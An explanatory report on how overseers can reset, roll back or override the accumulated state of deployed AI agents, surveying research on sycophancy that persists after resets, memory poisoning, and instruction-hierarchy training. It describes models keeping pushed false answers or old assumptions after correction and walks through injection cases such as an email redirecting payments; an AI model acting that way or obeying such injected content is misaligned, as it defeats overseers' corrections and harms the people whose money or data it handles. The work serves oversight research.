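# Can overseers reset, roll back or override the accumulated state of an AI model or agent?

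## What state drives a deployed model, and what would it mean to recover it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and these normally don't change after the model is deployed. A chat assistant's behavior also depends on the earlier part of the conversation. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a file editor or a payment system. Its behavior depends on the conversation too, as well as on notes from previous sessions, files it has written and the effects of its past actions. A system's accumulated state is everything other than the trained weights that has built up in use and affects what the system does next.

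Sometimes that state contains something wrong, e.g. a user's false claim, an instruction planted in a web page, or a misread figure. An overseer then needs a way to return the system to a known condition. The overseer may be the developer that trained the model, the operator that built a product on it, or the user. Their powers differ a lot, and the person who notices an error often can't access the part of the state that contains it.

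### Why fixed weights do not fix behaviour

A model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible output $y$ given the text it receives, the context $C$:

$$P_\theta(y \mid C)$$

Changing $C$ while $\theta$ stays fixed changes the probabilities. The model retains nothing between calls. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation every time. A chatbot appears to remember earlier turns because a program re-sends the transcript with each call. The developer can also insert assistant turns that the model never produced, and the model receives them in the same form as real ones.

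Both companies also offer to store the transcript on their own servers. Anthropic's version, still in beta, deletes a conversation within an hour of its last use. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default and sets no such limit on stored conversations. Storing it there changes who holds the history, but the model still conditions on all of it.

The program that assembles the model's input is called the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness builds a list of items, each with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and sends the list to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it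 requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the list and calls the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the user gets a reply. The harness then adds the user's next message to the end of the same list.

The user's words make up little of a deployed model's context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which 7,850 tokens (chunks of text, often a short word each) load before the user types a 45-token request. The agent then opens a file, which adds 2,400 tokens to the context but only one line to the user's screen. So the on-screen transcript is a poor guide to the effective context, the information the model conditions on when it produces its next output.

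Ordinary use can shift a model's stated beliefs and its behavior. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked several models the same questions before and after a task. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety queries. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2% on political questions after reading long texts, with no debate involved. Web research moved GPT-5's stated beliefs by only 1.7%, so the amount depends heavily on the activity. These models are more than a year old, and the exact figures probably do not carry over to current ones. The more durable finding is that stated beliefs and behavior shifted by different amounts. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's stated beliefs shifted by 24.9% and its choices of tool by 40.0%, which suggests that an overseer cannot check for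 drift just by asking the model for its opinion.

### The layers, and who can reach them

Shah and Kathrotia sort an agent's state into four stores: the working context with its cache, the session history, persistent memory, and the environment. A finer division helps in working out who can correct which parts of the state.

The system prompt holds instructions from the developer or operator, which the model is trained to rank above user messages. Users of Claude Code never see it. In Codex, OpenAI's server supplies the system message. The Codex program on the user's machine supplies the instructions and tool list that follow, and users can add instructions through a configuration file. Operators can rewrite their part between requests or add to it during a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how to append a system message that takes precedence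 over earlier ones.

The next part of the state is the conversation, which includes tool results and, on many models, the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The user sees some of this. The application holds all of it and can delete any part, but it can't always read every part, because OpenAI returns reasoning in encrypted form. Deleting a bad passage may not be enough, because the model may have restated it in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* therefore advises developers who remove secrets or injected text from a history to also remove every block of reasoning after the first place the text appears.

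When a conversation nears the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, the harness or the provider compacts it. Compaction replaces older turns with a shorter summary so that work can continue. With the service that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model writes the summary, and the developer can choose the moment, keep recent turns word for word and supply a different summarising prompt. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Advanced API Usage* likewise has developers pass back an opaque item without modifying it. An operator can keep or discard such an item but cannot strike out one line of it. (Summaries also lose things that overseers want kept, which is a separate problem.)

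Persistent memory is information stored outside a conversation and retrieved in later ones. In Claude Code it is partly a file of notes that the model writes, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes load at the start of each session. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the general cycle in two steps. Before session $t$ the system retrieves stored items relevant to the request $x_t$, and after the session it updates the store with a record $\tau_t$ of what happened:

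$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $M$ is the store, $\rho$ the retrieval method, $c_t$ the retrieved text and $U$ the update. An error in $M_{t-1}$ can reach $c_t$, affect what the agent does, and so enter $\tau_t$ and $M_t$ as a new entry. Yang and colleagues use "persistence" for the survival of the original entry and "propagation" for the appearance of new ones. Deleting the original addresses only persistence. Whether a user can view or edit the store depends on the product.

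An agent's local environment consists of its workspace files and running processes. Anyone with access to the machine can inspect them. The agent can also change them, and whatever it writes to a file may return to its context when it next opens that file. A process that has already loaded a file keeps its own copy in memory even if somebody later corrects the file.

The KV cache is the layer that overseers are least likely to see. To produce a token, a model compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier position, and uses the match scores to weight those positions' value vectors. The keys and values of earlier text do not change as later text arrives, so servers store them instead of recomputing them. This usually saves time without changing the output. If a server reuses the cache only when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens, the cache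 cannot bring deleted text back. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, examine a case where an application deletes a passage from its transcript but continues a server session that still holds the passage's keys and values. The model then conditions on text that is not in the request, and the application has no sign of this. Only whoever runs the inference server can inspect or clear the cache directly.

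The last kind of state is held by outside services, such as banks, mailboxes and other companies' databases. The agent changes it through whatever permissions it has, and the services' owners decide what anyone can see or reverse.

### One wrong account number

An invented example illustrates the spread. A manufacturer uses an agent to pay supplier invoices, about forty a day. At nine one morning, the agent receives an email, apparently from a supplier named Harlow Castings, giving a new bank account number. The number is wrong, whether through a typing error or fraud. The agent saves it to persistent memory, makes three payments to Harlow that day, and schedules a fourth for Friday. Around noon, the harness compacts the conversation. At five o'clock, the accounts manager notices the error.

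| Layer | What could sit there by five o'clock | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing, unless the harness pastes remembered supplier details into it | The operator |
| Conversation | The email, the details of each Harlow payment, the model's reasoning about them | The operator, through the application |
| Compacted summary | A line recording Harlow's new account, possibly inside an encrypted item | The operator, by discarding the whole summary |
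| Persistent memory | The original note, plus later records of payments to that account | The operator, or the user if the product allows it |
| Files and processes | The supplier spreadsheet, and a reconciliation script that loaded it at noon and is still running | Anyone with access to the machine |
| KV cache | Keys and values for the text above, while the server keeps the session | Whoever runs the inference server |
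| Outside services | The bank's list of payees, three completed payments, Friday's scheduled one | The bank, on request and perhaps not in full |

One email has produced about a dozen copies, and the accounts manager, who is only a user, can directly reach perhaps two or three of them. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in which an email misstates a user's preference so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to an address in the message. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might leak every later invoice too, long after the email has left the context.

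### Reset, rollback and override

A reset is an attempt to make the system act as if the accumulated state were absent. The overseer can tell the model to ignore the state ("disregard the earlier account number") or remove it, for instance by opening a new conversation. An instruction only adds text to the context and leaves the earlier text in place. Shnaidman (2026) bases an experiment on this distinction in *Reset Is Not Recovery*. In the invoice case, clearing only the conversation is not enough, because the next session loads the wrong number from memory.

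Rollback means restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of selected state, and continuing from it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, model an agent system as a set of components, of which a checkpoint covers some subset $K$. A rollback returns the components in $K$ to their saved values and leaves the other components and the outside world as they are. The subset $K$ is called the recovery boundary, and real tools draw it in very different places. Suppose the manufacturer restores a complete copy of the agent from eight in the morning. This removes the wrong number, but it also removes the record of the day's payments, so the agent may pay some thirty-seven other suppliers a second time. Wu and colleagues produced a duplicate payment of this general kind in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents.

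An override leaves the accumulated state in place and adds an instruction meant to outrank it. For example, the operator might append a system message giving Harlow's correct account number. This is quick and loses no work, but every copy of the wrong number remains. The override therefore works only as long as the model gives the new instruction more weight than the wrong number, in this session and in every later one that retrieves the old note. The sentence "use the old account" can serve as a reset or an override, depending on what it asks for, but either way it only adds text to the context.

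Unlike any of these, stopping the system halts the loop but changes nothing in storage, so a restart can pick up the same error. Stopping may not prevent the harm either, because the bank will send Friday's payment whether or not the agent is running. Retraining changes $\theta$, which normally only the developer can do, and it would affect everyone who uses the model. It also wouldn't correct the wrong number here, because that number was never in the weights.

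### What counts as recovery

Full recovery needs a standard of comparison, and the natural one is the clean counterfactual: how the same system behaves on the same input when the unwanted state was never present. For a model answering questions, recovery is full if

$$P_\theta(y \mid C_{\text{recovered}}) = P_\theta(y \mid C_{\text{clean}})$$

for every question an overseer might ask. Shnaidman measures the shortfall as the probability the model gives a particular wrong answer $w$ after a recovery attempt $\rho$, minus the probability it gives that answer in a clean context:

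$$\Delta^{\rho} = p^{\rho}(w) - p^{\text{clean}}(w)$$

Subtracting the clean copy's error rate matters because a model may give some wrong answers without being prompted toward them. If a clean copy of the invoice agent never picks the wrong account and the corrected agent picks it 8% of the time (again, invented figures), the gap is 0.08, or eight misdirected payments in every hundred to Harlow. A manager who tried the corrected agent once would have a 92% chance of seeing the right account, so one correct result is very little evidence that the correction worked.

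The standard is harder to apply to agents. The clean counterfactual for five o'clock is an agent that had the right number all along and has also done a day's work. No saved copy of that agent exists, because the eight o'clock checkpoint lacks the day's work and the current state contains the error. Getting from either to the counterfactual takes selective repair, which removes the unwanted content while keeping everything useful.

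Overseers may have to settle for a lesser goal, and it helps to say which one they have met. One is restoring the state, meaning that chosen components match an earlier copy. Wu and colleagues show why this can fail even when the copy is perfect. In their example, a coding agent removes malware from a repository, scans the result and records a pass. If a rollback brings back the infected files but leaves the record of the pass, the two form a combination that never existed before, and the agent may release the malware as verified.

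Another goal is to restore behaviour, so that the system acts as a clean one would, whatever remains in storage. Zhang and Yang prove that restoring everything the model attends to is enough to restore its effects, but not necessary, because a model can hold stale content and happen not to act on it. Restored behaviour may satisfy an accounts manager who cares only about where the money goes, but the evidence for it covers only the inputs somebody has tried. A differently worded invoice next month could still lead the system to use the old number.

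The weakest goal is to stop further harm. No more money goes to the wrong account, including Friday's payment. The three completed payments can't be undone, so overseers try to offset them with new steps, called compensating actions, such as asking the bank to return the funds.

These differences matter because an overseer whose corrections take effect can fix an error and keep the system working. If the corrections do not take effect, or the overseer cannot tell whether they have, the overseer can only stop the system or let it continue. Stopping is expensive for a company that pays forty invoices a day through an agent, so the company will be under some pressure to keep the agent running.

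## Does telling a model to disregard earlier conversation restore its behaviour?

The easiest way for an overseer to correct a model is to tell it something like "ignore what I said earlier about the account number". Anyone who can type into the conversation can do this without losing useful work. In the models researchers have tested most closely, such an instruction usually weakens the influence of the earlier text but seldom removes it, whereas deleting the text almost always works. Current frontier models may respond better to the instruction, but nobody appears to have published the same test on them.

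The way models read their context gives some reason to expect this. When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier position $i$ a share of its attention,

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ and $k_i$ are the query and key vectors from the previous section and $d$ is the number of components in each. An exponential is never zero, so every passage still in the context gets some share. An instruction to ignore a passage can shrink that share, but it is only what *When the Loop Closes* (2026) calls "a competing signal". How much influence survives depends on what the model learned in training, and only experiments can settle that.

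### A comparison with a clean copy

Shnaidman ran the most direct experiment, on seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which concentrates on common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many fields. Shnaidman picked one wrong answer to each question at random before any model saw the question.

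Shnaidman then asked each model the same question in several contexts. The clean context contained only the question. In the pressure context, a scripted user pushed the wrong answer three times, saying first that it "might be" right, then that they were "pretty sure" of it, and finally that it was "definitely" correct. The model answered after each push. Shnaidman then applied one of nine recovery operations and asked the question again. The score was based on the probability of each option letter as the next token, so it captures even shifts too small to change the model's top choice.

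The measure is the gap $\Delta^{\rho}$ from the previous section, which is the wrong answer's probability after recovery minus its clean probability. Shnaidman calls this gap sycophancy hysteresis. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, and hysteresis is a physics term for an effect that outlasts its cause.

On MMLU-Pro, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave the chosen wrong answer an average probability of 0.091 in the clean context. Under pressure this rose to 0.925. When the user then told it to reset the conversation and ignore the earlier preference completely, the probability fell only to 0.726, still about 0.63 above the clean-context level. The reset therefore undid roughly a quarter of the increase. The model got only 27% of the questions right in the clean context, but it got 79% of those wrong after pressure and reset, so the errors were not simply due to the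 model being bad at these questions.

To count as recovered, a model's averages on a benchmark have to pass five tests at once:

- The gap is at most 0.025 in either direction.
- Accuracy is no more than 0.010 below its clean value.
- The probability of the correct answer is no more than 0.025 below its clean value.
- Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, is no more than 0.100 above its clean value.
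- The probability of the top option is no more than 0.100 below its clean value.

The entropy and top-option tests rule out a model that avoids the wrong answer only by becoming unsure of everything. Qwen2.5-1.5B's gap is about 25 times the permitted maximum.

### Which operations work

Seven models and two benchmarks make fourteen pairs. The table gives the number that recovered under each operation.

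| Operation | What the model receives | Pressure turns | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | A request to reset and ignore the earlier preference | Kept | 2/14 |
| User retraction | An admission that the user's earlier claim was wrong | Kept | 2/14 |
| System reset | A system message warning of incorrect pressure from the user | Kept | 2/14 |
| Self-verification | A request to check the facts internally first | Kept | 3/14 |
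| Neutral summary | A short note that no user claim counts as verified | Replaced | 11/14 |
| Factual reconstruction | A fresh statement of the task, with earlier claims excluded | Replaced | 12/14 |
| Fresh context | The question alone | Deleted | 14/14 |
| Truncation | The reset request and the question | Deleted | 14/14 |
| Trusted evidence | The reset request and verified information | Kept | No count reported |

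A fresh context scores perfectly almost by definition, because the model receives the same prompt as in the clean context. Truncation is more informative because it keeps nearly the same wording as the ordinary reset and removes only the history, so the wording can't explain why the ordinary reset fails.

The neutral summary and the reconstruction failed on a few pairs. Neither contains any hint of which answer the user had pushed, so leftover pressure can't explain those failures. The changed wording of the prompt probably caused them, which suggests that the five tests are strict enough to fail a model that has recovered for practical purposes. Some of the verbal resets may also have failed only because the tests are strict. For example, after an ordinary reset on TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong answers 0.058 *less* probability than in the clean context, which is outside the permitted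 range. Under a looser rule that Shnaidman also reports, the ordinary reset works for three pairs, all on TruthfulQA. The main result doesn't depend on the strictness, though, because every model kept a gap of at least 0.18 on MMLU-Pro.

The results on MMLU-Pro are probably worse because the models know fewer of the answers, so a confident claim sways them more. Even with the history deleted, they answered only 27% to 46% of its questions correctly. Shnaidman also blended the scores after a reset with the clean scores to find the smallest clean share that would bring the model back within tolerance. That share averaged 34% on TruthfulQA and 61% on MMLU-Pro.

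The system reset did no better than the user's own request, but this is weak evidence about system prompts. The warning came at the start of the context, before the messages it warned about. For four of the fourteen pairs, it went into the user's last message instead, because the two Gemma models have no separate system role. The evidence about self-verification is even weaker, because the model had to answer with a single letter and could not verify anything in writing first, as a current reasoning model would.

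### How much of the history has to go

For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the pressure turns one at a time, strongest first, while keeping the final reset request. The mean gap was 0.462 with all three turns, 0.408 without the strongest, and 0.278 with only the mildest. It fell to about zero (0.001) only when that turn was removed too. So a single mild suggestion, plus the model's reply to it, was enough to produce more than half of the full gap, even with an explicit request to ignore it. An operator who edits a transcript but overlooks one passage may lose most of the benefit.

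Several controls help isolate the cause. A history of the same length with neutral reminders left no gap (-0.007), so length alone isn't the cause. When the user pushed the *correct* answer, the model gave it a probability of 0.755 after the reset, so repeated insistence doesn't harm accuracy by itself. Wrong answers to which the clean model gave a probability of only 0.0001 still rose to 0.230. To test whether the model was just repeating a letter, Shnaidman shuffled the option labels for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA. The model chose the old letter at about the chance rate, but it chose the old wrong answer under its new letter 55% of the time.

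In a further control, the earlier context only noted that "some people mention" the wrong answer. The gap was 0.165, compared with an average of 0.303 across all pairs after pressure and reset. Mention seems to account for a good part of the effect, though Shnaidman is right that it can't explain all of it. The gap fell to 0.072 when the context called the answer incorrect, and to 0.046 when it quoted the answer as an earlier user's claim that shouldn't count as evidence. The comparison isn't exact, because the answer is mentioned once in these versions and pushed three times in the pressure history. Still, the results suggest that rewriting a false passage in place works better than leaving it and arguing against it afterwards.

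Much depends on who rewrites the conversation. Shnaidman's neutral summary was a fixed text that left out every claim. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) tested methods closer to ordinary practice, on writing, planning and coding tasks in which the user corrects an early misunderstanding. Models often acknowledged the correction and then kept working from the old assumption. None of the prompting or memory methods eliminated this problem, and it was worse with a running summary than with the raw history, probably because a summary can keep the old assumption but omit that the user has withdrawn it.

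### Supplying the right answer

The ninth operation leaves the whole history in place and adds a block of trusted evidence. Average accuracy was 92.9% with this operation, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset, and the model chose the pushed answer on 4.3% of questions, compared with 41.2%.

However, Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmarks' own reference answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro reached 90.3%, about twice what the best of these models achieved with a clean history, so this is closer to telling the model the answer than to restoring its earlier behaviour. The approach is useful to an overseer who knows the correct information. For example, an accounts manager who has confirmed a supplier's real account number should state it instead of just asking the agent to forget the wrong one. The approach doesn't help an overseer who only knows that something in the last two hours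 of conversation was unreliable.

### The model's own replies

A pressure history contains the model's answers as well as the user's claims. Under strong pressure, Qwen2.5-1.5B put 92.5% of its probability on the wrong answer, so its answers in the transcript mostly repeat the error. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the effect of the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself.

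Other researchers have studied the second factor alone. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the hypothesis formally. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer, $U$ everything the user has written so far and $R$ the model's earlier replies. Then, on average,

$$P_\theta(y^* \mid U, R) < P_\theta(y^* \mid U)$$

The model would do better if it couldn't see its earlier replies. The proposed reason is that each reply commits the model to an interpretation of the task, and the model keeps that interpretation even after the user provides information showing it is wrong.

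Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested models on 48 mathematical word problems whose facts arrive over four to nine turns. The user messages were identical in every run, but the model's earlier replies were either kept in the context or removed. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems with its replies and 90% without them, and Mistral-7B solved 6% and 35%. Llama-4 Scout also did better without its replies, rising from 85% to 96%, but with so few problems this could be chance. Removing replies also shortens the context, so Şenol doesn't attribute all of the difference to what the replies contained. Nobody pressed a false claim, so any harm from the replies arose in ordinary use.

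Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had a more recent model, GPT-5.2, continue 150 recorded real conversations. Another model flagged 14.3% of the turns for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. In the most common type, GPT-5.2 kept to the approach of an earlier reply even though the user had tried to change it, which is the case that matters to an overseer. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length and re-ran 96 of the flagged turns, none of the new replies had the carried-over problem.

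That result is less striking than it sounds, because material can't carry over from replies that are no longer there, and some of the errors might have vanished on a second attempt even with the original history. It does show that long contexts in general aren't the cause. The recorded replies came from the original chats, not from GPT-5.2, yet in one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it. A model apparently treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own.

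Given these findings, operators can keep the user's messages and drop or shorten the model's replies instead of deleting everything. Huang and colleagues found that dropping the replies lowered quality modestly, while replacing them with one-sentence summaries often worked better than keeping the full text. Either change removes only part of the problem if the false claim came from the user.

Operators also can't count on noticing the problem from a model's answers, which can become more consistent as they become less accurate. In a second experiment, Şenol had models track budgets, stock levels and similar records over 100 turns. The models got roughly 60% of the first five questions right but only about 10% of those after the twentieth, even when the questions didn't get harder. Giving the models a correct summary of the records, computed by a separate program, kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage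 points higher. The summary also shortens the context and removes the models' earlier replies, so those replies may account for only part of the difference. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 0.61 to 0.08, the similarity between its repeated attempts at the same turn rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Old values that were once correct

A related line of research involves no persuasion. Psychologists use "proactive interference" for the way older memories disrupt recall of newer ones, as when someone writes last year's date in January. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests for this effect in language models. The model reads a stream in which 46 categories each receive between 3 and 400 successive values, then must report the latest value of each. Accuracy on this simple task fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and at first the errors were mostly older values.

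Wang and Sun then told models to forget all previous updates to a category, which improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates. The instruction also made errors cluster on the values just before it, as though it had drawn attention to them. Announcing that a new session was beginning did little. When asked, models could correctly describe where the answer would be, but they still retrieved the wrong value.

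Wang and Sun did improve performance by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asks for the current values and the assistant gives them, followed by a new user turn that opens a fresh task. With this in place, Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 150 updates about as well as it normally handled 30 to 45. The earlier updates were still in the context, so deletion isn't the only method that can work. Turn boundaries and a task that looks finished seem to affect these models more than a plain request to disregard earlier text does. But the method reduces the influence of everything before the boundary, including material the overseer wants to keep.

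Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 family, and asked for the first value as well as the latest. Average accuracy on the latest value dropped from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Every model recalled the first value better than the latest. The study adds breadth and newer models, but it didn't test any instruction to ignore old values, so it doesn't show whether resets work.

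The most important result may be an exception to the average. On a scale where perfect recall scores about 188, GPT-5 scored 186 for first values and 99 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Wang and Sun had described interference as a fundamental constraint on language models. The score of Claude Opus 4.5 makes it look more like a weakness that some ways of building and training a model largely fix. (An alternative is to make the model itself discount outdated entries in its cache, as Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes, but Xie has tried this only on a toy model with 793,000 parameters.)

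Interference and Shnaidman's hysteresis are separate quantities, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. In the interference tests, the model has to pick the right entry from hundreds of similar ones, and nobody argues for the old values. In Shnaidman's test, the model has to weigh a user's claim against its own knowledge, and three short turns are enough to produce the effect. An invoice agent might face both interference from a supplier that has changed banks several times and pressure from an insistent email. In both kinds of test, asking the models to ignore text that remained in view had much less effect than the overseer wanted.

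### Retractions that remove too much

The failures so far all involve too little change, but a retraction can also cause too much. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one version, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. After the user withdrew the priority, B was still the right choice, but accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. When the withdrawal made another candidate the right choice, accuracy was 93.1%.

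The models did respond to the retraction, but they tended to discard the conclusion together with the fact that had supported it. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Explicit instructions to reassess the remaining evidence added only 3.2 percentage points on average across four kinds of task. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) on this task added 44.5 points, but only 2 to 6 points on the others.

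Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Shnaidman's finding that retractions are too weak. In Park and colleagues' tasks, the user withdraws one named fact, and the context contains everything needed for the new answer. In Shnaidman's, the model has to fall back on information from training, often after repeating the wrong answer itself. Park and colleagues also found that models often failed to change their answers on harder logic problems. On one benchmark, only 42% of responses were correct when the answer should have changed.

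Both errors matter to someone correcting an agent. If the accounts manager tells the invoice agent to disregard the email from Harlow Castings, the agent might still use the account number. It might also stop treating Harlow's invoice as due, although a purchase order elsewhere in the conversation supports it. Checking whether the agent still uses the account number would not reveal whether it has wrongly stopped treating the invoice as due.

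### What newer models do

The models Shnaidman tested date from 2024 or earlier, and none is close to today's best systems. The questions were multiple choice, the pressure was scripted, and a single random draw determined both the questions and the wrong answers. Some exploratory runs with open-ended answers gave weaker and more variable results. The exact counts are therefore a poor guide to how a current product would behave.

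Some newer models resist false claims so well that they have little to recover from. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by placing false premises in earlier turns in five ways, ranging from a statement attributed to the model itself to an explicit instruction. GPT-5.4 Mini adopted none of the premises in 500 sessions. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5-Air behaved differently from it and recovered differently. The sessions drew on only ten cases, so GPT-5.4 Mini could still fail on other material.

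*SPINE* (2026) tested sycophancy over many turns and found that every model gave way to pressure more often as the conversation went on. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave way least. Models that held out better were also more likely to return to the correct position after a partial concession, an encouraging sign that resistance and recovery improve together. However, they returned to it while the pressure continued, which is different from responding to a reset.

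Anthropic has tested whether models can correct a conversation that has already drifted. Its evaluators take real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly and have a new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. Among the Claude 4.5 models, Opus changed course in 10% of cases, Sonnet in 16.5% and Haiku in 37%. Anthropic later used the method on Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and explained that the sycophantic opening makes the task harder because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. These cases are deliberately difficult and the model has to notice the problem for itself, so an explicit request to disregard the earlier turns might produce much higher rates.

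The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could give a frontier model Shnaidman's contexts, let it reason before answering, and sample a few hundred answers if the provider doesn't reveal probabilities. A second version could keep the user's false claims but replace the model's replies with filler, as Huang and colleagues did. That would show whether a reset fails because of the user's claims or the model's replies.

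## Does the system prompt override what has accumulated?

Unlike a user, an operator can put a correction in the system prompt, which developers train models to rank above user messages. The best current models almost always obey a system prompt instruction when a user directly tries to override it, and most of them follow most standing rules for at least a dozen turns. There is much less evidence about how models behave when a long history contradicts the system prompt, which is the situation an overseer faces when something has gone wrong.

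### A ranking the model learns

The harness labels each message with a role such as system, user or tool. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the label determines the message's authority when instructions conflict, and that developers fix the set of labels during training. The model receives the labels as extra tokens in the same sequence as the rest of its input. Training rewards the model for following the instruction whose label has more authority.

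Training determines how much weight a model gives the system prompt, and no separate program enforces its priority. A database with access control does have such a program, which blocks a clerk with read-only access from writing, however the clerk words the request. In a model, one network processes all the messages together, and lower-ranked text still affects the output. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes cases in which a model internally gives the user's request more weight than the system prompt's constraint. Software normally does control which messages are labeled as system messages, so a user who types a fake one has only written a user message containing those words.

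Wallace and colleagues introduced this ranking in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the original order as system, user, tool. OpenAI later added a role for application developers:

$$\text{system} \succ \text{developer} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{tool}$$

where $\succ$ means "outranks". Guo and colleagues also define what obeying the order means. Let $S_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $A_i$ the responses that the $i$-th role's instructions permit, counting from the top. Each role in turn narrows the set:

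$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap A_i$$

The model should follow each lower role as far as the higher roles allow. If following a role's instructions would leave no allowed response, the model should ignore those instructions and keep the previous set of allowed responses, so $S_i = S_{i-1}$.

The definition covers only conflicts between instructions, but much of what accumulates in an agent's context is claims, notes and past replies. In the invoice example, the email claims that Harlow Castings has a new account. A system prompt telling the agent to pay approved invoices on time doesn't conflict with that claim, so an agent that followed the ranking perfectly would still use the wrong account number. The prompt would conflict with the email if it included the instruction "Pay Harlow only into the account ending 4471", so the operator has to know what the error is before precedence can help.

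The rank of a piece of text also depends on where the harness puts it. The email arrives as a tool result, which has the lowest rank. But if the agent saves the number to memory and the harness pastes remembered supplier details into the system prompt, the same number now has the highest rank.

### Whose instructions prevail

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level. A small set of hard rules binds both operators and users. Most other policies are defaults that people can change, so a user who asks the model to insult them can generally override the default against abuse. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and none of the changes named in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concerns the ranking of authority levels.

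Under these rules the developer can correct an operator, and the operator can correct a user. The accounts manager, as a user, outranks the email from Harlow. But if the wrong number has got into the operator's system prompt, the rules rank that prompt above the manager, and a model that follows them well will resist the manager's correction.

Ranking messages by role doesn't settle conflicts between two messages of the same rank. For operators, Anthropic's rule is that a later system message prevails, but when users contradict themselves, the outcome depends more on the model's judgment. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a user asks the model to keep some exam scores secret and later requests a report that would be more complete with them. Llama-3.1-8B kept the scores secret 80.1% of the time.

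### What training achieves

OpenAI's most detailed public account of hierarchy training comes from Guo and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). Each task begins with a simple high-ranking instruction, such as "answer only yes or no". A second model then writes a lower-ranking message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, testing drafts on GPT-5-Mini and revising them before submitting one. A short program checks whether the final response obeys the rule. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure reflects the wrong priority rather than a lack of skill. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

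Average performance across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and performance against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Graders liked the model's answers slightly less after training, preferring them to an older OpenAI model's 66% of the time instead of 71%. The model's rate of correct choices when developer and user messages conflicted rose from 83% to 95%, so the training helped operators control users. But when system and developer messages conflicted, the model chose correctly 86% of the time both before and after training, so the training didn't help OpenAI correct operators.

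The newest models score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% on tests in which a user tries to override system or developer instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, already failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. The success rate in resisting malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

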